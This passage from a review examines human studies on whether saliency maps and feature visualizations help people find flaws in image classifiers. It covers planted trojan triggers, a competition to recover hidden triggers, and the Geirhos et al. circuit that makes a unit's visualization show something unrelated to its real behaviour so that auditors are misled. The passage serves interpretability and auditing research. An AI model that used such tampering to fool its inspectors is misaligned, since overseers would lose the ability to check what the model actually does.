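Maps mostly helped with tasks about the model when the model was wrong, but they helped with tasks about the image only when the model was right. Müller's explanation is that viewers judging the model have to notice that it is doing something odd, while viewers judging the image have to find the right part of it. A mistaken model's map points them to the wrong part. In one medical study, maps led doctors to diagnose disease in normal images. Müller found no convincing evidence that maps help with ordinary image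 classification, whether easy or hard.

The type of question alone does not predict whether maps will help. No study in the review found consistent benefits from maps when people had to predict a model's output, and Colin and colleagues' three experiments used the same question but gave different results. Müller therefore also looked at what people had to work out. Maps were best at revealing biases and did not help people understand why a model confused similar classes.

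Müller calls the evidence on biases the most consistent in the review, but it comes from only eight publications, three of which (by Ribeiro, Colin and Fel, each with colleagues) used huskies and wolves. Two more are the studies in which people rated models for sale, and Adebayo and colleagues, who ran them, doubted that the maps were effective. Müller also counts studies without weighting them by size or quality, and only 53% of the studies reported any statistical analysis of people's performance.

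### Metrics and ratings as substitutes

Studies with people are slow and expensive, so researchers often evaluate saliency maps with mathematical metrics or by asking people for their opinion. *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025) compared both methods with a prediction task. The 166 participants, graduates in information or communication technology, saw maps made with Grad-CAM, LIME or Guided Backpropagation. For each of 12 ImageNet classes, they studied three images with maps, estimated how often a ResNet-50 classified images of that class correctly, and predicted which of six more images it would get right.

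The three evaluations disagreed:

| Measure | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in estimated accuracy (percentage points) | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions for single images | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Best score on mathematical metrics (out of seven) | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Trust and satisfaction | no significant difference | no significant difference | no significant difference |

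People estimated accuracy best with Grad-CAM, though its lead was small. Guided Backpropagation scored best on the metrics, even though it had failed the 2018 randomization tests. The study had no group without maps, so it cannot show whether Grad-CAM improved people's estimates or only worsened them less than the other methods did.

Kares and colleagues also tested whether a map's metrics predicted how well people estimated the model's accuracy. In several cases, people did better with maps that scored worse. For example, they did better with Grad-CAM and LIME maps that changed more when the image changed slightly, which counts as a defect on that metric. These associations are less certain than the published significance levels suggest. Everyone who judged a class with a given method saw the same maps, so each metric had only 12 values per method. The statistical model also accounted for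 differences between people but not between classes.

*Benchmarking XAI Explanations with Human-Aligned Evaluations* (Kazmierczak, Azzolin and colleagues, 2026) presents PASTA, the largest collection of opinions about explanations. PASTA contains 633,000 ratings from 24 people, covering 20 explanation methods and 1,000 images. Raters judged, among other things, whether an explanation matched how they would explain the predicted class, whether it could be trusted and whether it was easy to understand. The researchers trained a program to predict these ratings, so that developers can score new explanations without recruiting people.

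Ratings of how well a visual explanation agrees with a person's own don't measure whether people can detect flaws, and they can even favour explanations that hide them. Suppose a network recognizes wolves by the snow. A person would explain the label "wolf" by pointing to the animal, so raters should score a misleading map that highlights the wolf above an accurate one that highlights the snow. The accurate map would get a low score even from a rater who may well have used it to notice the flaw.

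Kazmierczak and colleagues acknowledge that optimizing for ratings alone is risky. When they adjusted a saliency method to maximize the predicted agreement rating, the maps began highlighting some areas without basis and omitting others. In one example, the predicted rating rose from 4.13 to 4.32 while a measure of faithfulness to the network fell from 0.098 to 0.033.

Explanation methods can also rank differently depending on whether researchers measure people's opinions or their performance. PASTA's raters generally preferred saliency maps to explanations based on named concepts. But in Müller's review, saliency maps did worse in 76% of the 25 studies that compared them with extended versions or other kinds of explanation, although many of those studies set out to promote the alternative. Müller also cites *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable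 AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) as evidence that the better of two methods can depend on which measure researchers use.

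## Experiments with feature visualizations

In the prediction experiments so far, people predicted a model's final answer. Researchers mostly use feature visualizations to study single units inside a network, so in the matching test people predict a unit's activation. Someone who has learned from the pictures that a unit responds to dog fur should expect a spaniel to activate it more than a bridge would. This ability is necessary for finding flaws, though far from sufficient, because someone who can't tell from a picture what a unit responds to can't tell that it responds to a hospital tag.

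In most of these studies, a unit is one filter of a convolutional network, and the researchers average its activation over all positions in the image.

### Which image activates the unit more?

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020), Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues ran the first such test on units inside a network. They used Inception V1 (also called GoogLeNet), trained on ImageNet, and made the synthetic images with the method from the Distill article *Feature Visualization*.

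Participants saw nine reference images on one side of the screen that activated a unit strongly, and nine on the other side that activated it very weakly. Two new photographs appeared between them, and participants chose the one they thought activated the unit strongly, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They then learned whether they were right. The reference images were synthetic in some trials and photographs from ImageNet in others, and a third set of trials had no reference images.

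The researchers intended the photographs as a simple baseline, but people did better with them than with the synthetic images. Ten people familiar with convolutional networks were right 92% of the time with photographs, 82% with synthetic images and close to 50% with no references. Their correct answers were also almost four seconds faster with photographs.

A second experiment, with 10 experts and 13 laypeople, varied the number of reference images:

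| Reference images | Photographs | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment, nine strong and nine weak | 92% | 82% |
| Second experiment, nine strong and nine weak | 91% | 72% |
| Second experiment, one strong | 73% | 64% |

Experts did no better than laypeople. The score for synthetic images fell ten points in the second experiment, which used the same display but a different selection of units. The usefulness of synthetic images may therefore depend a lot on which units researchers test. Many publications show only one synthetic image per unit, and in that format people were right just 64% of the time.

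As in the experiment with the bus and train detectors, a general readiness to say "yes" cannot affect the score. The share of correct answers converts directly to sensitivity:

d′ = √2 · z(share correct)

In the first experiment, d′ works out to 1.29 for synthetic images and 1.99 for photographs. It measures how well people separate images that activate a unit strongly from images that do not, an easier task than separating flawed models from clean ones. The researchers also made the task as easy as they could by taking the two new photographs from the extremes of the unit's activation range.

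The photographs may have helped partly because people could match whole scenes. Suppose all nine references show dogs on grass and one of the two new photographs does too. A participant will choose that photograph without knowing whether the unit responds to the dog or the grass. Borowski and colleagues reasonably reply that people want explanations of how a unit behaves on real photographs. But a person looking for a spurious cue has to tell the dog from the grass, and participants could score just as well on this task without doing so.

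### Covering part of the image

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task in which matching scenes does not help. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square of 90 by 90 pixels covered. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more. Someone who knows that a unit responds to dogs' eyes should choose the copy in which the eyes are visible.

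The analysis covers five groups of 50 online workers, each of whom answered 18 questions with one kind of reference image or none. Workers without references were right 60% of the time, and those with synthetic images were right 67% or 68% of the time (the paper gives both figures). Those with photographs, a mixture of the two, or photographs blurred everywhere except in the most important patch were right 66% to 67% of the time. Photographs no longer did better than synthetic images, which suggests that much of their earlier advantage came from matching scenes. The references raised sensitivity (d′) from about 0.36 to 0.62.

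People without reference images beat chance because a network trained to recognize objects responds mostly to objects. The researchers tested two simple rules that need no reference images. Choosing the copy that hides less of the main object was right 63% of the time, and so was choosing the copy whose square covers the more uniform area, such as a patch of sky. People who saw the visualizations scored only about four points higher than these rules. The paper's two lead authors did the task themselves and scored only one to six points higher than the workers, so inattention doesn't explain the small gain.

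The assumption that a unit responds to the main object fails when the network relies on a spurious cue. Questions on which the simple rules give the wrong answer would be the most informative for flaw detection, but an average over all questions does not show how people did on them. The covered square also has a fixed size, so it often cannot separate neighbouring features.

### Larger networks and less extreme images

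Inception V1 was already old when these studies appeared. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) therefore repeated the first task, without covered squares, on nine networks. These ranged from Inception V1, with 6.8 million adjustable weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some had been trained on 400 million images rather than about one million. The researchers chose 84 units at random from each network, and 30 people judged each unit. They collected more than 130,000 answers from over 1,900 online workers, and 76,000 of the answers passed their quality checks.

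With photographs as references, people were right about 80% of the time for every network. Synthetic images were less helpful for every network tested with both. The researchers did not make synthetic images for the vision transformers because they found no generally accepted method. No network was easier to understand than Inception V1, and the newest ones were slightly harder. Synthetic images were clearly more helpful for a ResNet-50 trained to withstand tiny deceptive changes to its input than for an ordinary ResNet-50, but photographs were still better. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) also found differences among newer networks.

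More worryingly, a small change to the task greatly reduced accuracy. For two of the networks, the researchers replaced the most extreme new photographs with ones from around the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, which still activate the unit more than about 99% of images do. Accuracy fell almost to chance with synthetic references and steeply with reference photographs. It fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles.

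The less extreme photographs may have activated the units for some other reason, in which case the references no longer applied. The researchers checked that each unit's activations tail off smoothly, without a separate cluster at the top. This makes that explanation less likely but does not rule it out, because a unit that responds to cats, foxes and cars could also produce a smooth tail. Either way, the people had not learned how the unit behaves on most images. If a hospital tag raises a score only moderately, the pictures of what raises the score most may never include one.

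### An improved method

Some of the difficulty may come from how the images are made. Researchers developed the Distill method largely on Inception V1, and on deeper networks it tends to produce fine, cluttered patterns. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (Fel, Boissin and colleagues, 2023) introduced the MACO method to fix this.

MACO treats an image as a sum of waves of brightness, some broad and some fine. Each wave has a magnitude, which is its strength, and a phase, which determines where its crests fall. Fel and colleagues (2023) found that in a vision transformer the older method gives the fine waves far more strength than they have in real photographs. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over natural photographs and lets the optimization change only the phases:

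x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ))

Here r is the fixed magnitudes, φ is the phases, and F⁻¹ adds the waves up into an image x. People recognize objects mainly by phase, so the method can still produce recognizable shapes.

The researchers recruited 191 people online and tested them on a version of the covered-square task. One group saw images made with the older method and one saw no images. Two groups saw MACO images, which were plain for one group and had a mask for the other that faded out the parts the optimization had hardly changed. Everyone answered 57 questions about three networks: VGG16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

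The paper analyses the odds of a correct answer, meaning the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. Compared with no images, the odds were about twice as high with masked MACO images and 2.5 times as high with plain ones. Someone who would be right 60% of the time without images would be right 75% of the time with masked images and 79% with plain ones. Both versions also worked better than the older method, which was not significantly better than no images. The vision transformer was the hardest of the three networks to predict.

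This is good evidence that MACO produces more informative images, but the units in this study were output classes, such as "peacock", "broccoli" and "cowboy boot". A participant who recognized a peacock in the synthetic image only had to choose the copy that showed more of the peacock. The result does not show whether people would notice that a class score also responds to a background. MACO could even make this harder. Fel and colleagues (2023) acknowledge that an image may have to depart from the natural range of magnitudes to reveal a spurious feature.

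The study also shows that the baseline depends heavily on details such as where the squares are placed. In a pilot with 42 people, one of the two squares often landed on the background, and people without any images were right 83% of the time. The researchers then moved that square onto another object or another part of the same object.

They also excluded 17 people who scored significantly below chance, with about 21 or fewer correct answers out of 57. Guessing alone would put only about six of 191 people that low, so some of the 17 probably misread the question and picked the image that the network favoured less. That is a reasonable ground for excluding them, but if the images themselves misled some of the 17, the exclusion would make those images look better than they were.

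### Altering a network to falsify its images

An auditor may have to inspect a network whose builder wants to sell it. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) showed that the builder can choose what the auditor sees in feature visualizations.

Their first trick relies on the fact that a feature visualization starts as noise and never looks like a photograph at any step. It is therefore easy to train a small classifier that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for synthetic images, and theirs was right 99.49% of the time. Let E be its output. Let F be the activation of a unit that responds to feathers, and D that of a unit that responds to doughnuts. The researchers combined them into a new unit, A:

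A = max(0, F − k·(1 − E)) + max(0, D − k·E)

The number k is very large. For a photograph, E is 1, so the second term is zero and A equals F. During feature visualization, E is 0, so the first term is zero and A equals D. The unit therefore responds to feathers in every real photograph, but its visualization shows a doughnut. The circuit consists of ordinary parts, since taking the larger of zero and some value is a standard operation in these networks.

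Geirhos and colleagues manipulated the feature visualizations of every unit in the last layer of Inception V1. They could replace each unit's visualization with another unit's, or make units show the Mona Lisa. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only slightly, from 69.1% to 68.7%.

A second trick needs no classifier. Synthetic images activate units far more strongly than photographs do, so the researchers added units that stay at zero until the activation exceeds anything photographs produce. Visualizing all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 then produced nearly the same image each time, and the network's accuracy did not change.

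Geirhos and colleagues say that such tampering may rarely be a realistic threat, and present it mainly as proof that a unit's visualization can be unrelated to what the unit does on photographs. An auditor who also looked at the photographs that most activate unit A would see feathers and notice the mismatch. This precaution is sensible but incomplete, because researchers in other work cited by the paper manipulated the top photographs as well.

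### Different paths through the layers

Nobody had tampered with the networks in the human studies, so Geirhos and colleagues tested whether an ordinary Inception V1 also processes synthetic images and photographs through different units. If a synthetic image for the class "cat" explains how the network recognizes cats, it should activate roughly the same units in the intermediate layers as photographs of cats do.

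For each layer, they recorded the activations that an image produced and correlated them with those of another image. They scaled the correlations so that two photographs of the same class score 1 on average, and two photographs of different classes score 0. In roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, synthetic images scored close to 0 against photographs of their own class, which means a synthetic image of a cat was about as similar to a photograph of a cat as to one of a pizza. Similarity rose only in the last third.

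Some difference is expected. Photographs of aeroplanes share blue skies as well as wings. A synthetic image that isolated the wings would correctly leave out the sky, and so would score below 1 even if it were a perfect explanation. Geirhos and colleagues also accept that a synthetic image may differ from photographs in simple features such as texture. But the scores are also low in layers that supposedly respond to parts of objects, where a good synthetic image of a cat should have something in common with a photograph of one.

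Given this finding, people cannot assume that the network processes synthetic images as it processes photographs. The images can still be useful, because people who saw them in the first forced-choice task did much better than chance.

### What the proofs rule out

Geirhos and colleagues also proved that feature visualization cannot come with a general guarantee. They considered an ideal version, which finds the images that activate a unit least and most and reports both activations. They then asked how well a person could use this information to predict the unit's activation for any other image.

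Suppose two units each have a single input, the brightness of one pixel, which runs from 0 to 1. The first unit's activation jumps to nearly 1 as soon as the pixel is slightly bright, then rises gradually to 1. The second unit's activation stays near 0 until the pixel is almost fully bright, then jumps to 1. Both activations are lowest at brightness 0 and highest at brightness 1, so the units' visualizations are identical. At brightness ½, however, the first activation is close to 1 and the second is close to 0. Nobody can tell from the visualization which unit it shows, so the safest guess for the activation at that brightness is ½.

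The theorem says that this happens in general. For any unit f and any rule for reading visualizations, there is another unit f′ with the same visualization for which the rule's largest error is at least

(f_max − f_min) / 2

where f_max and f_min are the highest and lowest activations. A person who ignored the images and always guessed the midpoint would never do worse than that. The result holds for neural networks in general, for trained ones, and even for units whose activation only ever rises with each input. A person cannot even be sure of predicting whether an activation will be nearer the maximum or the minimum. The guarantee returns only under very strong assumptions, for example that the activation is a straight-line function of a single input.

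These proofs concern the worst case and do not show that real networks contain many units like the two in the example. The researchers themselves call feature visualizations useful. The proofs also cover only what can be inferred from the two extremes, whereas in practice a person can look at photographs or edit an image and measure the result. Still, the near-chance scores at the 99th percentile are what one would expect if people can infer little about the rest of a unit's range from its maximum.

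People can find a flaw without being able to predict every activation. If the visualization of the class "pre-puberty" contains a hospital tag, they have reason to suspect that the tag raises the score, and they can check by adding a tag to an X-ray. A visualization without a tag is much weaker evidence that tags don't affect the score, because a tag might raise the score on ordinary X-rays without appearing in the image that raises it most. Geirhos and colleagues similarly advise using feature visualizations to explore a network, not to confirm what it does.

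### Finding planted triggers

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested whether synthetic images help people find flaws. They planted trojans, flaws that make a network give a particular wrong answer whenever a certain trigger appears. Testing the network on ordinary images would reveal a trojan only if some of the images happened to contain the trigger. A synthetic image could in principle reveal it anyway, because the optimization that produces the image is not limited to existing images.

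The researchers put 12 trojans into a ResNet-50 by altering a small share of its training images, for example one in 3,000 for each patch.

| Type of trigger | Example | How often the triggers worked |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | A smiley emoji makes the network answer "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| Style | Redrawing the image in the style of a jaguar makes it answer "vizsla" (a breed of dog) | 82–100% |
| Natural object | A fork in the photograph makes it answer "cicada" | 31–43% |

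The first experiment tested 16 saliency methods on images that already contained a patch. Most of the methods struggled to highlight the patch better than a simple edge detector did.

They then tested nine ways of synthesizing or searching for images that raise the score of the wrong class. For each trojan, participants saw ten such images and chose the trigger from eight options, so random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time. A thousand people took part: 100 saw images from each method, and another 100 saw images from all nine.

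With the best single method, people chose the right trigger 49% of the time, averaged over the 12 trojans. If everyone who did not recognize the trigger guessed at random among the options, about 42% recognized it. Combining all nine methods gave the highest score, but not by a significant margin.

The Distill method, with which people had scored 82% and 72% in the forced-choice task, did not convincingly succeed here. Another form of feature visualization, which generates the image with a small network, was among the better methods. The other methods that did well find patches that make a network misclassify photographs. One produces the patches with an image generator, and another, called SNAFUE, searches for them in a collection of natural images.

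How reliably a trigger worked did not determine whether people could find it. The style triggers almost always made the network misclassify images, but no method helped people identify them. People found some of the natural object triggers, which worked less than half the time.

The researchers also visualized ten units inside the network that were closely linked to the wrong class. This helped less than visualizing the class score, probably because a network uses many units together to recognize a fork, and most of the ten images showed something irrelevant.

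Wong, Santurkar and Madry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, changed a network's last layer so that people have far fewer features to inspect. This layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of features. Normally most of the weights are not zero, so a person would have to understand a great many features. They refitted the layer so that most weights are exactly zero. In their experiments, people predicted the model's behaviour, looked for spurious correlations and examined misclassifications. The method can be applied to any network whose last layer has this form. But the refitted layer may weight the features differently from the original, so a flaw in the sparse network may not be present in the original network.

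The trojan experiment is the most direct test of whether feature visualizations expose flaws, but it made the task easier in several ways. Participants knew there was a trigger and chose from eight options that included it. Someone who sees vague prongs in an image can pick "fork" from a list without being able to name it unprompted. Casper and colleagues (2023) add that networks learn trojans unusually strongly, so real flaws may be harder to find. Participants never saw images for a class without a trojan and could not answer "none of these", so the study did not measure how often people would report a trigger that wasn't there.

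### The 2024 competition

The same network also contained four trojans whose triggers the researchers kept secret. They used the network for a public competition, described in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024).

In the first challenge, teams tried to beat the 49% record with new methods on the 12 known trojans, again with 100 people choosing from eight options. Yun and colleagues set a new record with an improved image generator. It penalizes patches that look like the wrong class itself, because the image that most raises the score for "cicada" will usually show a cicada. Another entry, Prototype Generation, had this problem. Its method is close to ordinary feature visualization, and the team found that the strong natural features of a class tended to hide the trigger. The entry came last of four in the ranking on the competition's web page,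 MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes*.

In the second challenge, the teams themselves had to guess the secret triggers, using any method. They knew that each trigger was a natural object and which class it produced, but had no list of options. The table shows their wrong guesses in quotation marks.

| Method | Spoon | Carrot | Chair | Potted plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RFLA-Gen2 (Yun and colleagues) | found | found | found | found |
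| TextCAVs | found | found | found | found |
| FEUD | found | "basket" | found | found |
| Prototype Generation | found | found | found | "Christmas tree" |
| SNAFUE | found | "barrel" | "white dog" | "boxing gloves" |

The teams were right in 15 of 20 cases. Random guesses would almost never be right without a list to choose from, so this result shows that experts can identify some hidden flaws exactly. But these specialists had months to work on a single network, and they knew which four classes to examine.

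TextCAVs also found all four triggers, but it produces words instead of pictures. It is a version of TCAV that needs only a concept's name, such as "carrot", instead of example pictures. It ranks many concepts by how much more strongly the class score responds to them in the tested network than in a clean ImageNet network. RFLA-Gen2 also compares the network with a clean one, so both teams that found all four triggers had such a comparison. An auditor can download a clean network for the same classes if the model classifies ordinary photographs, but a hospital's own X-ray model may not have one.

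Across the two studies, at least one method helped people identify each patch and natural object, but none helped them identify the style triggers. Casper and colleagues (2024) leave open whether the methods fail to depict a style or people fail to recognize it. One could test this by showing people real photographs redrawn in the style of a jaguar, with the same eight options. If they still could not pick the jaguar, a better visualization method would not help.

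## Trials in which people decide whether to trust single predictions

Most people who use an image model never audit it. A doctor, for example, sees a patient's X-ray, the model's diagnosis and perhaps a saliency map, and has to decide whether to believe the diagnosis. Experiments on such decisions test whether people catch an error in one prediction, not whether they can find a flaw in the model.

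A flawed model can often be right. For example, a model that predicts heart failure for every patient with obesity will be right about all those who do have heart failure. A model without any systematic flaw still makes occasional mistakes. Someone could therefore reject many wrong predictions and never suspect the model, or distrust a flawed model whose predictions have all been right so far.

These experiments are still relevant to flaw detection, because users encounter a systematic flaw as a series of wrong predictions with odd-looking maps. In the example, doctors would see repeated false diagnoses of heart failure, each with a map that highlights body fat. If the maps don't make them doubt any of these diagnoses, they are unlikely to suspect the model. The same measures also apply if rejecting a wrong prediction counts as a hit and rejecting a correct one counts as a false alarm.

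### Clinicians with a biased model

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this with a model they had deliberately made flawed. Between April 2022 and January 2023, 457 physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 US states took part. The researchers randomly assigned 226 to see a model's predictions with saliency maps and 231 to see the predictions alone.

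Each clinician read up to nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, they judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) were causes. Accuracy was the share of these judgements that were correct. Two cases came without AI, as a baseline. Six came with a model's predictions, which were biased in three cases and standard in the other three. In the remaining case, a hypothetical colleague gave advice that was always correct, according to Live Science's *Biased AI can make doctors' diagnoses less accurate*.

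The model scored each diagnosis from 0 to 100, and clinicians in the map group saw a Grad-CAM map for any score above 50. According to a copy of the trial's registration on the website Syfrah, there were three versions of the biased model, and each clinician saw one. The first always gave a high score for heart failure if the patient's body mass index was 30 or more, the second for pneumonia if the patient was 80 or older, and the third for COPD if the X-ray had gone through a certain image filter. Each version's predictions for the other two diagnoses were standard. Clinicians did not know whether they were seeing a standard or a biased prediction.

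For the pneumonia version, the researchers trained a model to predict age and presented it as a predictor of pneumonia. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one of the model's maps, which highlights bones outside the lungs. One of the researchers told Axios that the maps for the heart failure version highlighted body fat (*AI guardrails can fall short in health care*, 2023).

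Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how far each kind of help moved them from this baseline.

| Predictions | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, no map | +2.9 | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard, with map | +4.4 | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased, no map | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased, with map | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

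With biased predictions, clinicians who saw maps did 2.3 points better than those who did not, but the difference was not significant. The maps were also associated with a gain of 1.5 points when the predictions were standard, so there is little sign that they specifically helped expose the flaw. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the explanations did not mitigate the harm, but the confidence interval for the 2.3-point difference runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the maps could have made the loss slightly worse or recovered nearly two-thirds of it.

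An average over three diagnoses also understates the bias's effect, since the model was biased on only one of them. If the whole loss fell on that diagnosis, clinicians' accuracy on it dropped by about 34 points. The Hospitalist, a medical news site, reports that the loss came mainly from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed conditions the patients did not have. This would be expected if they followed a model that diagnoses pneumonia in everyone over 80. Live Science reports that they also chose the correct treatment less often, 55.1% of the time with biased predictions, whether or not they saw maps, compared with 70.3% without AI.

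Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the explanations to be obvious and had expected participants to notice that something was wrong with the model. The explanations may have been less obvious to the participants, none of whom were radiologists. A hospital physician who sees coloured patches over the collarbones may not know whether a model can find signs of pneumonia there. The image filter changes the whole X-ray, so a model's reliance on it is even harder to recognise.

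Unlike most experiments with planted flaws, the trial included a sound model for comparison and a group that saw predictions without maps. But it measured clinicians' diagnoses, not whether they suspected a flaw, so a clinician who noticed the highlighted bones and still thought pneumonia likely counts the same as one who ignored the map. Clinicians also saw only three biased cases, mixed with three standard ones, which gave them little chance to recognize a pattern. The result is strong evidence that maps do not reliably protect untrained users from a biased model, but it does not show how often users detected the flaw.

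### Everyday objects and dog breeds

Ordinary mistakes are easier to study in large numbers. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (2021), Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen showed 320 online participants photographs, each with the label and confidence score that a ResNet-34 network had assigned. Participants decided whether each label was right. About half judged ImageNet photographs of all kinds, and the rest judged photographs of dogs labelled by breed.

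Participants were split into five groups of at least 30. One group saw only the label and the confidence score. Two groups also saw saliency maps, one made with Grad-CAM and the other with Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the part of the image that gives the predicted class the highest score. Another group saw the three training photographs of the predicted class that the network represented most similarly to the test image. The last group saw heat maps from a program that highlights the most conspicuous object without using the classifier.

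The network had labelled a third of the photographs correctly and a third incorrectly. The remaining third were adversarial, meaning the researchers had altered them very slightly to make the network fail. On ImageNet, people were right 72.4% of the time without an explanation, 72.6% with Grad-CAM, 73.9% with Extremal Perturbation and 76.1% with the training photographs. People did significantly better with the training photographs than with Grad-CAM.

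On dog breeds, none of the explanations helped. People scored 61.7% without one, 60.6% with Grad-CAM, 56.7% with Extremal Perturbation and 57.2% with the training photographs. Of the two saliency methods, only Extremal Perturbation lowered scores significantly. The training photographs also lowered them significantly, by about as much.

The table leaves out the adversarial photographs and shows how often people accepted right and wrong labels. Sensitivity (d′) follows from the two percentages.

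| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet: right / wrong labels accepted | ImageNet: d′ | Dogs: right / wrong labels accepted | Dogs: d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 86% / 39% | 1.34 | 75% / 58% | 0.47 |
| Grad-CAM | 89% / 41% | 1.47 | 78% / 61% | 0.50 |
| Extremal Perturbation | 87% / 40% | 1.37 | 79% / 68% | 0.35 |
| Map that ignores the classifier | 84% / 40% | 1.25 | 71% / 54% | 0.46 |
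| Training photographs | 89% / 37% | 1.58 | 80% / 67% | 0.39 |

On dog images, the explanations changed how readily people accepted a label more than how well they told right labels from wrong ones. With Extremal Perturbation, people accepted slightly more right labels and many more wrong ones. Nguyen and colleagues observe that heat maps tend to highlight the main object whether the label is right or wrong. A map that covers a dog's body fits "Gordon setter" as well as it fits any similar breed, but a layperson may take it as confirmation of the label.

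#### When accepting more looks like an improvement

Nguyen and colleagues chose the unaltered photographs so that the network had labeled half of them correctly, and included many that it had labeled wrongly with high confidence or correctly with low confidence. In everyday use, most labels are correct and have high confidence. They therefore also estimated how each group would have done if every type of photograph had appeared as often as it does in the full datasets.

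The reweighting reversed the result for the training photographs. On dog breeds, the people who saw them had been among the worst, but in the reweighted estimate they were the best, at 82.9%. They also beat the network alone with a simple confidence threshold, which scored 81.1%. The same answers scored higher because these people had accepted 97% of the correct labels that the network was confident about, compared with 87% for people without an explanation, and such labels make up most of the full dataset.

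Heat maps raised people's scores on ImageNet in the same way. In the reweighted estimate, people without heat maps scored 84.8%, and those with them scored up to four percentage points higher. Even the heat maps that ignored the classifier improved scores somewhat, so part of the gain cannot have come from information about the classifier. An explanation that makes people more trusting will appear to help as long as most predictions are right, but it will also make people slower to notice when a flaw produces a run of wrong predictions.

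Expertise did not obviously change the results. Eleven machine learning researchers also did the ImageNet task, and the five who used Grad-CAM were right 68.0% of the time, compared with 76.7% for the six who used training photographs. These groups are too small to show much more than that the network's errors can mislead experts too.

### Explanations that make wrong predictions convincing

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) hid the class names so that people had to judge a prediction by its explanation. They ran 19 online studies with 50 people each. In one task, participants saw an image with one prediction and its explanation, and said whether they thought the prediction was correct.

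The researchers compared four kinds of explanation. Grad-CAM and BagNet produce heat maps, but BagNet is a network that adds up evidence from small regions, so its maps show the sums it actually computes. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of the image with patches from training photographs. ProtoTree arranges these comparisons as a series of yes-or-no decisions.

| Images and explanation | Right predictions accepted | Wrong predictions accepted | d′ |
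|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 0.15 |
| Birds, BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 0.50 |
| Birds, ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 0.53 |
| Birds, ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 0.09 |
| ImageNet, Grad-CAM | 70.8% | 55.2% | 0.42 |
| ImageNet, BagNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 0.04 |

People accepted more than half of the wrong predictions in every case. Kim and colleagues (2022) attribute this to confirmation bias, a tendency to believe a prediction once it comes with an explanation. The experiment cannot establish that cause, because no group judged predictions without explanations. The researchers left out such a group because they reasoned that, with class names hidden, it would have had nothing relevant to go on. It would still have shown how often people answer "correct" by default. The finding of low sensitivity does not depend on that comparison.

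In a second task, participants could not rely on a default answer. They saw four possible classes for one image, each with its own explanation, and picked the one they thought was correct. With Grad-CAM maps of birds, they chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the network's prediction was right and 26.4% of the time when it was wrong, which is close to the 25% expected from guessing. On the images the network got wrong, they identified the class it had predicted 53.6% of the time, so the maps gave them some information about the network's prediction but did not help them tell whether it was correct.

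Participants still liked having the explanations. They said they would switch to a model without explanations only if it were more accurate, by an average of 6.2 percentage points for low-risk uses and 10.9 points for high-risk ones.

A viewer could in principle combine weak evidence from many single predictions. If the viewer's errors are independent, averaging n judgements multiplies d′ by √n. At the d′ of 0.15 found for Grad-CAM and birds, a viewer would need about 44 predictions to reach a d′ of 1, and at the 0.42 found for ImageNet, about six. This assumes that the viewer keeps a tally, and that the flawed model is always wrong and the clean one always right. A model with a real flaw would make both right and wrong predictions, so detecting the flaw would take more of them. But the flaw might also be easier to spot than these figures suggest, because the model's maps would keep highlighting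 the same irrelevant thing, as they did in Colin and colleagues' husky and wolf experiment.

### Clinical studies up to 2025

Many more medical studies have appeared since the trial with the biased model. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations, nearly half of them from 2025. The median study had ten participants and the largest had 118. The reviewers rated only eight of the studies as having a low risk of bias.

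One of these eight tested whether a map adds anything to the prediction. Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade gliomas, a type of brain tumour, on 25 MRI scans each. The surgeons gave a grade without help, then after seeing the model's prediction, and again after seeing a SmoothGrad map. According to the preprint by Jin and Fatehi, the researchers chose SmoothGrad from 16 methods because it did best on computed tests of truthfulness, so they did not pick a weak method.

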